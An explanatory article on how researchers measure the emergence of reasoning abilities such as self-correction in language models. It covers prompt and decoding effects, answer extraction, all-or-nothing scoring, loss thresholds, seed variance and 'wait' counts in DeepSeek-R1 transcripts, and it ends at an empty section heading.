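# Measuring the emergence of reasoning abilities in language models

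## What it means for a reasoning ability to emerge, and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. They don't program in rules of arithmetic or logic, so the ability to multiply two numbers, or to notice and correct a mistake, develops during training. Researchers say that such an ability emerges when larger or more trained models have it and smaller or less trained ones lack it. To find when it emerges, they run the same test on a series of models and compare the scores. However, a model can have an ability and still score zero, and several of the causes have little to do with reasoning.

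### Training stages and checkpoints

Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During next-token training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A model with no other training is a base model. It has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers do most of the next-token training in one long stage called pre-training. Many then add mid-training, a shorter stage of next-token training on selected text, which often includes plenty of worked reasoning.

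In reinforcement learning (RL), the training signal instead comes from an automatic check of the model's answers to problems, mostly in mathematics and code. Training rewards correct answers, which makes similar replies more likely. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer, and a reader can see the model make and fix mistakes in it.

Real models go through more stages than these. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of the Olmo 3 models, lists six for the version that specialises in reasoning: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning, tuning on preferences between replies, and RL. If the finished model corrects its own mistakes, any of the six could be responsible. Researchers therefore also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.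 *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested OLMo-2, an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems at 25 points in pre-training and 12 in mid-training. Pre-training covered 3,896 billion tokens and mid-training only another 50 billion, so the mid-training checkpoints are much closer together.

### From a question to a point on a curve

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems. In a problem of this kind, a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30, and the task is to find how many are left. The answer is 66.

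The tester first puts the question in a prompt, which may also include an instruction, a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) and, for a model trained on conversations, the markers that separate a user's message from a reply. The prompt's wording and format alone can make a capable model score poorly. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions lose accuracy without their usual markers, while some base models may do better with the bare question. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run the mathematics testing platform MathArena, report that the words "think step by step" in their prompt for some reason made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early and fail fairly easy problems. Its results improved significantly once they deleted the phrase.

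The model then produces its reply one token at a time. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same reply. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws. Suppose that after "12 × 8 =" the model gives 96 a probability of 45% and 86 a probability of 55%. Greedy decoding produces 86 every time, so the model scores zero on the problem, although almost half of its sampled replies would contain the right product. Average scores over a whole test change less than that. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports differences of up to 7 percentage points between one greedy run and three sampled ones, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying only the temperature shifted accuracy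 by as much as 15 points.

Every test also sets a token budget, the maximum length of a reply. A reply that reaches the limit usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. This especially penalizes self-correction, because a model that writes 86, notices the mistake three lines later and starts again needs more tokens than a model that made no mistake. Testers try to set the limit high enough. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) allowed one model 512 tokens and allowed 4,096 to two others that reason at greater length. Even a generous limit can be too low. On a set of hard contest problems, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 frequently reached a limit of 128,000 tokens until they switched on an outdated setting that the software had warned them against.

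Next, a program called an extractor must find the answer in the text. The GSM8K extractor in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after four hash signs, then for one inside a typeset box, then for one after "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it takes the last number that stands alone. It found a number in more than 99.9% of replies, though not necessarily the model's final answer. For example, if a correct solution ends with "so 66 rolls are left of the original 96", the last rule extracts 96 and the solution is marked wrong.

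Answer extraction can distort comparisons between training stages as well as individual scores. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), the base model Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about a runner's average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained further with RL put the letter B in a box. An extractor that recognizes only boxed answers marked the base model wrong and the RL model right. On 500 questions from the same multiple-choice test, the measured accuracy gain from RL was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with one that accepts either format. Across four pairs of base and RL models and three multiple-choice tests, Lyu attributes 82% of the apparent gain to answer format. A larger pair trained with a different recipe showed almost none of this effect, so the share depends on the models.

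Most of what a model learns can even be how to format its answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a small model for any reply from which a program could read an answer, right or wrong. The model's score on 500 competition problems rose by about 29%. Accuracy on some tests kept rising while the share of boxed answers stayed high, which suggests that reasoning may have improved too.

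*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers, replies with no readable answer, and requests that crashed or timed out, but it counts the last three as incorrect when computing accuracy. The answer key can also be wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues had 24 contest problems that the best models all failed, but only 12 remained after closer checking.

Finally, the tester averages the marks and plots the average as one point on a curve, with model size or amount of training on the horizontal axis. On a small test, the average can change only in large steps. AIME 2024, a popular test made from an American high-school contest, has 30 problems, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. A model that solves such problems once in 200 attempts will get all 30 wrong about six times in seven, and on the curve it will then look the same as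 a model that can never solve one.

A single model can have several of these failures at once. Hochlehnert and colleagues recorded a score of 3.3% for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 500 competition problems, and 57.5% for its instruction-trained version. When Lyu ran the same base model on other tests, nearly all its replies ran to the 2,048-token limit. The two studies used different token limits, so Lyu's result does not fully explain the low score, but it would be rash to treat 3.3% as the share of problems the model could solve.

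### Four claims about one correction

Suppose the reply to the baker's problem reads: "12 × 8 = 86. 86 − 30 = 56. Wait, 12 × 8 is 96. 96 − 30 = 66." The extractor reads 66 and the mark is right. Passages like this, among them the "aha moment" that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported from its RL training, have led many readers to conclude that a model has learned to correct itself. That conclusion could mean any of four things:

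- the model can correct such an error under some condition;
- it does so unprompted;
- it does so reliably;
- the correction is what produced the right answer.

One transcript is enough to show that a model has an ability under the conditions of that test. It doesn't show that the model uses the ability unprompted if the tester asked for it, for example by writing "check your work". Researchers call an ability latent when a model shows it under some conditions, without further training, but not under the ordinary test. They call the attempt to bring it out elicitation. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics. In 300 ordinary trials, three models never resolved a problem through something like divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence, but they wrote such solutions when asked directly.

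Asking models to correct their work helps some more than others. Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to prove false statements, then had them criticise and revise their attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, while GLM 5.1's rose from 12.1% to 12.5%. A model that does not correct its errors unprompted therefore may or may not be able to do so when asked.

Showing that a model cannot do something at all is harder still. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 128, or 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound holds only for the prompt and settings used in those attempts.

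Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts at the same problem. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula given in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025). A model that fixes the baker's sum in 5% of its replies has a 92% chance of fixing it at least once in 50 attempts. One such success is good evidence that the model can fix the sum, but no evidence that it usually does. An average over many problems can also hide the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times and solves nine of them at least once but none all four times. It scores 90%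 if one success per task is enough and 0% if all four attempts must succeed.

Transcripts give the least support to the claim about cause. In the baker's example, the right answer comes after the correction, but the model might have written 66 without the sentence that begins with "Wait". A model can also write "Wait, let me check", re-examine a correct step and change nothing, which is reflection but not self-correction. To find out whether a correction mattered, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes too. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, describes a general design for such interventions. Experimenters let the model do the earlier steps of a task itself, give it correct results for them, or give it wrong ones, and compare how often it gets the next step right. For the baker's problem, they would let the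 model do its own multiplication, give it the correct 96, or give it the incorrect 86. If it still reached 66 after being given 86, it would have recovered from an inserted error. It might still miss the same error if the error were its own, because a model makes its own errors where its arithmetic is weak.

Evidence that a correction causes the right answer would not show that the ability is reliable either, because a correction might fix the answer every time the model makes one but occur in only one reply out of a hundred.

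### What counts as emergence

Most researchers use the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022): an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the typical pattern they describe, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical size, then rises well above chance. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, the GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The size at which an ability appears can therefore differ between model families, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data, for example, would lower it. The same definition works for checkpoints of one model, with amount of training in place of size.

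Researchers disagree about whether emergence must also be sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, defined emergence by its sharpness and unpredictability and argued that both come mainly from how researchers score the answers. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), includes the word "suddenly" in its definition but reports that others contest it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, consider an abrupt rise neither necessary nor sufficient, and would find it more convincing to identify a compact mechanism inside the model that accounts for the ability. It seems best to leave suddenness out of the definition and measure the speed of growth separately, because an ability that grows slowly from nothing is still one that small models lack and large ones have.

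One reason to date the emergence of an ability is to identify which stage of training produced it. If the base model already corrects its errors, RL at most made self-correction more frequent, and a developer who wants more of it might do better to change the pre-training text. Skipping stages can help narrow down the source. *Olmo 3* (2025) also applies RL directly to the base model, which rules out the fine-tuning stages as the source of that version's abilities.

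The other reason is safety. Schaeffer and colleagues note the concern that larger models might one day acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. A sufficiently fine test of a current model could warn of later abilities if they grow gradually, but not if they appear all at once. In either case, a model's failure on a test is easy to misread. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or its next-token training. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later beat chance on that test at 540 billion parameters, without the design change GPT-3's developers had proposed.

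## How scoring rules and single training runs can create or hide a sudden jump

Wei and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, like those on simple arithmetic, stayed flat as models grew and then rose suddenly. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from history to medicine. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

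Wei and colleagues recognized that the scoring rule could make such curves misleading. An exact-match rule gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so it hides any improvement in answers that are still slightly wrong. On some tasks, the probability that small models gave to the right answers rose while their accuracy stayed at chance. But Wei and colleagues doubted that the scoring rule fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

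Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested in 2023 whether the scoring rule could create a sudden jump. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, and scored the same answers under two rules. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, while token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, improved smoothly. When they added more test problems, small models that had seemed to score zero solved a few, more than expected by chance.

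They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks where earlier researchers had found many of their examples. Over 92% of the abilities listed there as emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match, or a rule that gave full marks if the right option had the highest probability and nothing otherwise. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough rule. The models in both papers are long out of date, but the objection applies to any test with an all-or-nothing mark.

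### Ten steps and a single mark

Suppose a problem takes L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all right is pᴸ. The table gives this chance for problems of three lengths.

| Chance that each step is right | All 3 steps right | All 10 steps right | All 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 | below 0.00001 |
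| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

If the rows are five models of increasing size, even the smallest model solves some of the three-step problems. On ten-step problems, the smallest model seems to lack the ability altogether, and the middle model solves about a third. On thirty-step problems, the two smallest models both seem to lack the ability, and most of the improvement comes among the largest models. The models are the same in every column, so the size at which the ability seems to emerge depends partly on how long the test problems are.

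A test of 100 ten-step problems is too small to reliably detect a success rate of 0.001. The model has about a 91% chance of solving none of them, in which case the tester plots a zero. The test would need about 3,000 problems for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The score also responds very unevenly to progress. When p is 0.5, one more percentage point of accuracy per step adds about 0.02 points to the ten-step score. When p is 0.9, it adds about 4 points. The formula still gives a smooth curve, but the curve looks broken because developers train only a few sizes of model, each often several times larger than the last, and the accuracy per step can cross the steep part between one size and the next. A score that counts wrong steps has no steep part, because the average number of wrong steps in ten is 10 × (1 − p). For the five models, that average is 5, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

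Real problems do not meet the independence assumption exactly. Suppose a model's chance of getting each step right is 1 on half the problems and 0.8 on the other half, for an average of 0.9. It will solve 55% of the ten-step problems, not the 35% we would calculate by using 0.9 for every step.

Self-correction also changes the calculation, because the formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer. If a model repairs a share c of its wrong steps before continuing, each step ends up right with probability p + (1 − p)c. For a model with p = 0.9 that repairs half its errors, this probability is 0.95, and the ten-step score rises from 35% to 60%. A weaker model with p = 0.5 that repairs a fifth of its errors improves only from 0.1% to 0.6%, and it would still probably get every problem wrong on a 100-problem test. Yet it makes about one repair per problem, twice as many as the stronger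 model. A researcher who looks only at final answers could date the start of self-correction much too late.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) tested the formula on questions that require several steps of reasoning about Korean culture. Models scored near zero until training computation reached a certain level, then improved sharply. Scores on the individual steps predicted the results at every stage except the last, so accumulating errors could explain the earlier results but not the final one.

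Researchers also reported in September 2026 that success falls about exponentially with problem size. The formula predicts this if p stays fixed while L grows, because each added step multiplies the success rate by the same factor. If the problems varied widely in difficulty, the decline would instead flatten out, because the model would still solve the easy ones even when they were very long.

### Thresholds that remain under a continuous score

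An all-or-nothing scoring rule can create a jump, but some jumps may have another cause. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for thresholds that remain when the scoring rule changes. They also replaced model size on the horizontal axis, because size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. A small model trained on plenty of text can beat a larger one trained on less. For example, LLaMA-13B outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

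They used pre-training loss instead. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the pre-training loss is the average over all tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. All three model sizes followed the same curve of score against loss. Another 28 runs,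 with models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, largely followed the same curves, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder tests.

This result is compatible with the older curves drawn against model size. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains at any model size, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. A threshold in loss therefore corresponds to a threshold in size. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

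To answer the objection about scoring, they re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was simply the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, the measure that had made the jumps disappear when Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to LaMDA's multiple-choice answers. For N questions with C options each, it is

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

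Here ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model assigns to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect model scores 0. A model that always assigns 25% to each of four options scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75.

Both measures showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which Du and colleagues count as the level of guessing. In their example, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, while a model that always spreads its probability evenly gets a better score of 0.75. Neither model can answer the questions, so the score can improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 without any gain in knowledge of the subject.

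Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four BIG-Bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had re-scored. Their argument depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of answer options. If they did, choosing at random would give 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest model did better than that. On this reading, none of the smaller models had the ability, and the smooth curve hid that fact.

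They make a similar objection to another continuous measure, the probability of the right option's text. That probability can rise simply because the model is getting better at English, in which case the wrong options become more probable too. A multiple-choice score has to measure whether the model can tell the right option from the wrong ones.

The counter-evidence is good for exam questions but weaker for reasoning, because Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to MMLU and C-Eval. They scored GSM8K by exact match on the final answer, so the multiplication of errors could still explain its threshold. On MMLU, the threshold might mark the point where a model learns to answer with a letter. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, which counts against that explanation. Du and colleagues think the difference arises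 because RACE is easier. Its answers are in the passage, while MMLU requires outside knowledge. In either case, the MMLU scores begin to rise at a definite point and then climb gradually rather than suddenly.

### Loss as a measure of ability

Because loss predicted scores so well in these experiments, developers might consider following the loss alone and dispensing with tests. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for something close to this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. He also published OpenAI's own measurements. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), these cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the developers had held out of training.

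Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss measures how well a model compresses text, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so gains from that stage do not change it.

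Kaplan illustrates this with an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses a statistical method called item response theory. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this method puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, gives the following figures for OpenAI's models.

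| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. On Epoch AI's similar index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest index score. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

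*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. That is plausible, but the comparison does not separate the effect of RL from that of the rest of post-training, such as fine-tuning on written examples, or from that of the longer reasoning o3 writes before it answers.

Kaplan's figures do not contradict Du and colleagues, who tested base models trained on the same text, divided into tokens the same way. They note that losses from different training texts are not directly comparable, and that training a model to follow instructions can raise its scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Their threshold of 2.2 and OpenAI's figures of around 0.9 come from different texts, so the gap between the numbers does not measure the gap between the models. Even within its own series, OpenAI changed the method of dividing text into tokens from GPT-4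 to GPT-4o. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the measurements may not correct for this.

If the measurements are right, OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* gives related evidence from thousands of publicly released models. For most tasks, the best score that developers could reliably reach with a given computing budget followed an S-shaped curve that stayed stable over time, but mathematical reasoning was a notable exception. Neither the loss nor the computing budget is therefore enough to predict a model's score on this kind of reasoning.

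Loss is an especially poor guide to self-correction, even in base models, because it averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the start of a correction, such as the "Wait" after a wrong product, and further training raises the model's average probability for it from 1% to 50%. The loss on that token falls by 3.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004, a fifth of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 in the table. A change in how well the model predicts punctuation could easily hide a drop that small.

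Loss can also start to fall faster suddenly. Cotra and Denain plotted loss against release date and found that the loss figures for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast. This kind of change can occur when a developer starts to use computation faster or more efficiently, even if loss remains a smooth function of the computation used. A claim that an ability grew suddenly should therefore specify whether the growth was sudden relative to time, size, computation or loss.

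### The same model trained many times

In most of these curves, each point comes from a single training run. Training, like sampling, involves chance. A random seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times with different seeds and compared the outcomes.

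Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size. One of their tasks was addition, with sums up to length 35 in training and sums of length 40 in the test, so a good score required a method that works beyond the training examples. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some runs generalizing well and others poorly.

The most common result jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually across the same range of sizes, as did the average accuracy of those runs. In a second task, counting from one number to another, the researchers plotted each seed's results across sizes. With the same data and training settings, seed 93 gave a curve with a sharp break and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line.

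Training only one model of each size can make a steady trend look like a sudden jump. Suppose that a run scores 90% on a test if it learns a skill and 5% if it does not, and that the chance of learning the skill rises across five model sizes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs then rises in a straight line, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains one model of each size sees only individual scores. These might be 5, 5, 90, 90 and 90, which looks like an ability that emerges at the third size. A second developer using the same method might get 5, 5, 5, 90 and 90, and put the jump at the fourth. About 57% of such series would contain one clean jump. Most of the others would rise and fall, as in 5, 90, 5, 90, 90, and might lead someone to suspect a faulty test.

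The jump in any one series is real, in that the model after it has a skill that the model before it lacks. But the size at which it happened is not a property of the skill. Zhao and colleagues also found a true threshold, at a smaller size. No run succeeded at addition until models had three layers, or at least two attention heads (the components that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer. They take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at a size well above this minimum, so a researcher with only one run per size would probably overestimate it.

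Averaging across training runs can also mislead. On the counting task, accuracy among successful runs rose steadily as models got wider, but the share of runs that succeeded fell for a while. Average accuracy therefore fell and then recovered, which could be misread as extra width making models worse at counting.

Exact match could also explain the two groups here, since it could split a continuous range of skill into passes and failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each answer a continuous score, the loss on its worst token, and still found two groups. This is strong evidence that a continuous measure does not always turn a sudden jump into a gradual rise, although it comes from tiny models trained only on sums.

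Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much. For a more realistic test, the researchers instead took the base models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, reset their final layers to random values and continued the training. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0%. With 10% questions, its runs split into one group near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model had no group near 0% even with 10% questions.

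The models near 0% did not produce a valid option letter, so the runs that scored higher had mostly learned the answer format, with some exam knowledge in the better ones. The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test for more than one peak was significant (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs. Runs with similar overall loss can therefore differ in whether they have a particular skill. Du and colleagues could not examine this possibility because they had only one run per configuration. The 80 runs probably understate how much fully separate training runs would vary, because they all kept most of the same pre-trained parameters.

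### When the skill arrives during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when the jump occurs within a training run. They used Pythia, a family of base models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different seeds, with 154 public checkpoints per run.

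Their tasks are very simple. In one, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. They define the point of emergence as the first training step at which the right token is the most probable one. They assumed that a model does not lose the ability once it has gained it, and checked that this held, so they could use binary search instead of testing every checkpoint. Their estimate is the midpoint between the first checkpoint that succeeds and the one before it.

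Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models that learned it did so at widely different training steps, and larger models learned earlier on average. Runs also differed in when they learned two other skills: continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a probability. If all ten succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74% at the 95% confidence level, and if five succeed, it could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The study shows that the timing varies, but not exactly how the chance of success changes with size.

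The definition contains a threshold. If the probability of the right token rose gradually from 45% to 55% while that of its only rival fell from 55% to 45%, the model would pass from failure to success without any sudden change in the probabilities. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the right token, which stayed very small until the point of emergence and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so a jump between two of them took less than 1% of the training. The jump coincided with changes in the models' attention heads, a kind of internal evidence that a later section discusses.

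This answers the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues for these tasks, since probability is a continuous measure and the model has only one token to get right. But the models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models behave the same way. Repeating a string takes one prediction, whereas a model correcting a multiplication must at least compare the result with the right product, interrupt the solution and calculate again. It might learn each of these steps at a different time.

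### How much a smooth curve can establish

The Pythia experiments also show how abrupt changes can produce a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues used a single example for each task because different examples of the same task emerged at different training steps. Averaging over a thousand examples would blur those jumps into a slope. They see their results as support for the quantization model of neural scaling, which proposes that models learn many separate skills abruptly and that overall loss falls smoothly because there are so many of them. A smooth curve for average accuracy or loss is therefore equally compatible with gradual learning of every skill and with sudden learning of each skill at a different time. Researchers have to follow individual problems in individual runs to distinguish the two.

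A smooth curve can support a forecast. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders (2024)* describes a method that first uses the scale of training to predict loss on the task itself, not on text in general, and then uses that loss to predict accuracy. For OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. The average error across all tasks and both models was 4 points.

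Forecasts for long problems are more fragile because the multiplication that creates the apparent jump also magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.90 per step but the true figure could be between 0.88 and 0.92, the forecast ranges from 28% to 43% for a ten-step problem and from 2% to 8% for a thirty-step problem. The forecast also assumes that accuracy per step will continue its current trend, which past smoothness makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. On Du and colleagues' four harder tests, for example, a forecaster who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have extrapolated from a flat trend and missed the later improvement.

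A smooth curve does not show that a small model can already do the task. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time deserves partial credit, but it solves only about one problem in a thousand, which makes it useless to someone who needs correct sums. A later rise from 0.1% to 90% is a real change in what the model can do, even if its per-step accuracy grew smoothly. Exact match measures that change well, but it is a poor guide to when the underlying learning began.

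To study self-correction, researchers could record the share of errors that a model repairs as well as its final score. That share still counts each repair as a success or failure, so the probability the model assigns to the correcting token is a useful third measure. If all three rise together at one checkpoint, there is good reason to think the scoring rule did not cause the jump. But the same model trained with a different seed might learn to correct itself tens of thousands of steps later, or not at all.

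## Counting phrases such as "wait" in model transcripts

The simplest way to look for self-correction is to count phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in a model's transcripts. The best-known count comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reported an "aha moment" during reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags, but not directly for reflection. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its replies became much longer.

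The developers defined the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during reflection. The word was rare early in training, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more common after step 8,000. They also counted ten words that three people had chosen as signs of reflection. The list included "mistake" and "verify", but also everyday words such as "but" and "however". The total count of these ten words rose gradually to five to seven times its starting level.

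Longer replies have more room for every word, so a rising total may be weak evidence of how the model reasons. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the two DeepSeek models on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. Correct replies averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, eight times as many. If the transcripts that DeepSeek counted grew as much, the ten words became no more common per page of text. Length alone cannot explain the rise of "wait", though, because the word was almost absent at first and an eightfold increase would still have left it rare.

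The rise in "wait" may also have been sudden partly because DeepSeek raised its limit on reply length at about the same time. Until step 8,200, DeepSeek cut replies off at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and reply length jumped as a result. DeepSeek does not connect this change with the spread of "wait".

DeepSeek's well-known example of an "aha moment" is also ambiguous. The model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, rearranges, and later writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The example shows reflection, but a reader can't tell whether the model corrected anything, because the algebra shown before the interruption is correct and the example omits some steps and ends before the answer.

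Counts also rose and fell with reply length in a smaller experiment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* counted replies containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" on six mathematics tests. These replies became more common late in training on a single problem, when replies were also getting longer. In a run on about 1,200 problems, replies got shorter and the words became slightly rarer.

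The training algorithm can lengthen replies. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several replies to each question and makes the better ones more probable. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual version divides each reply's reward or penalty by its length. Each token in a wrong reply of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong replies over short ones. When they removed this division and a related one from the RL training of a small Qwen model, wrong replies became much shorter without any loss of accuracy. A count of "wait" could thus rise partly because the model has learned to write longer replies when it is wrong.

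### The same phrases before RL

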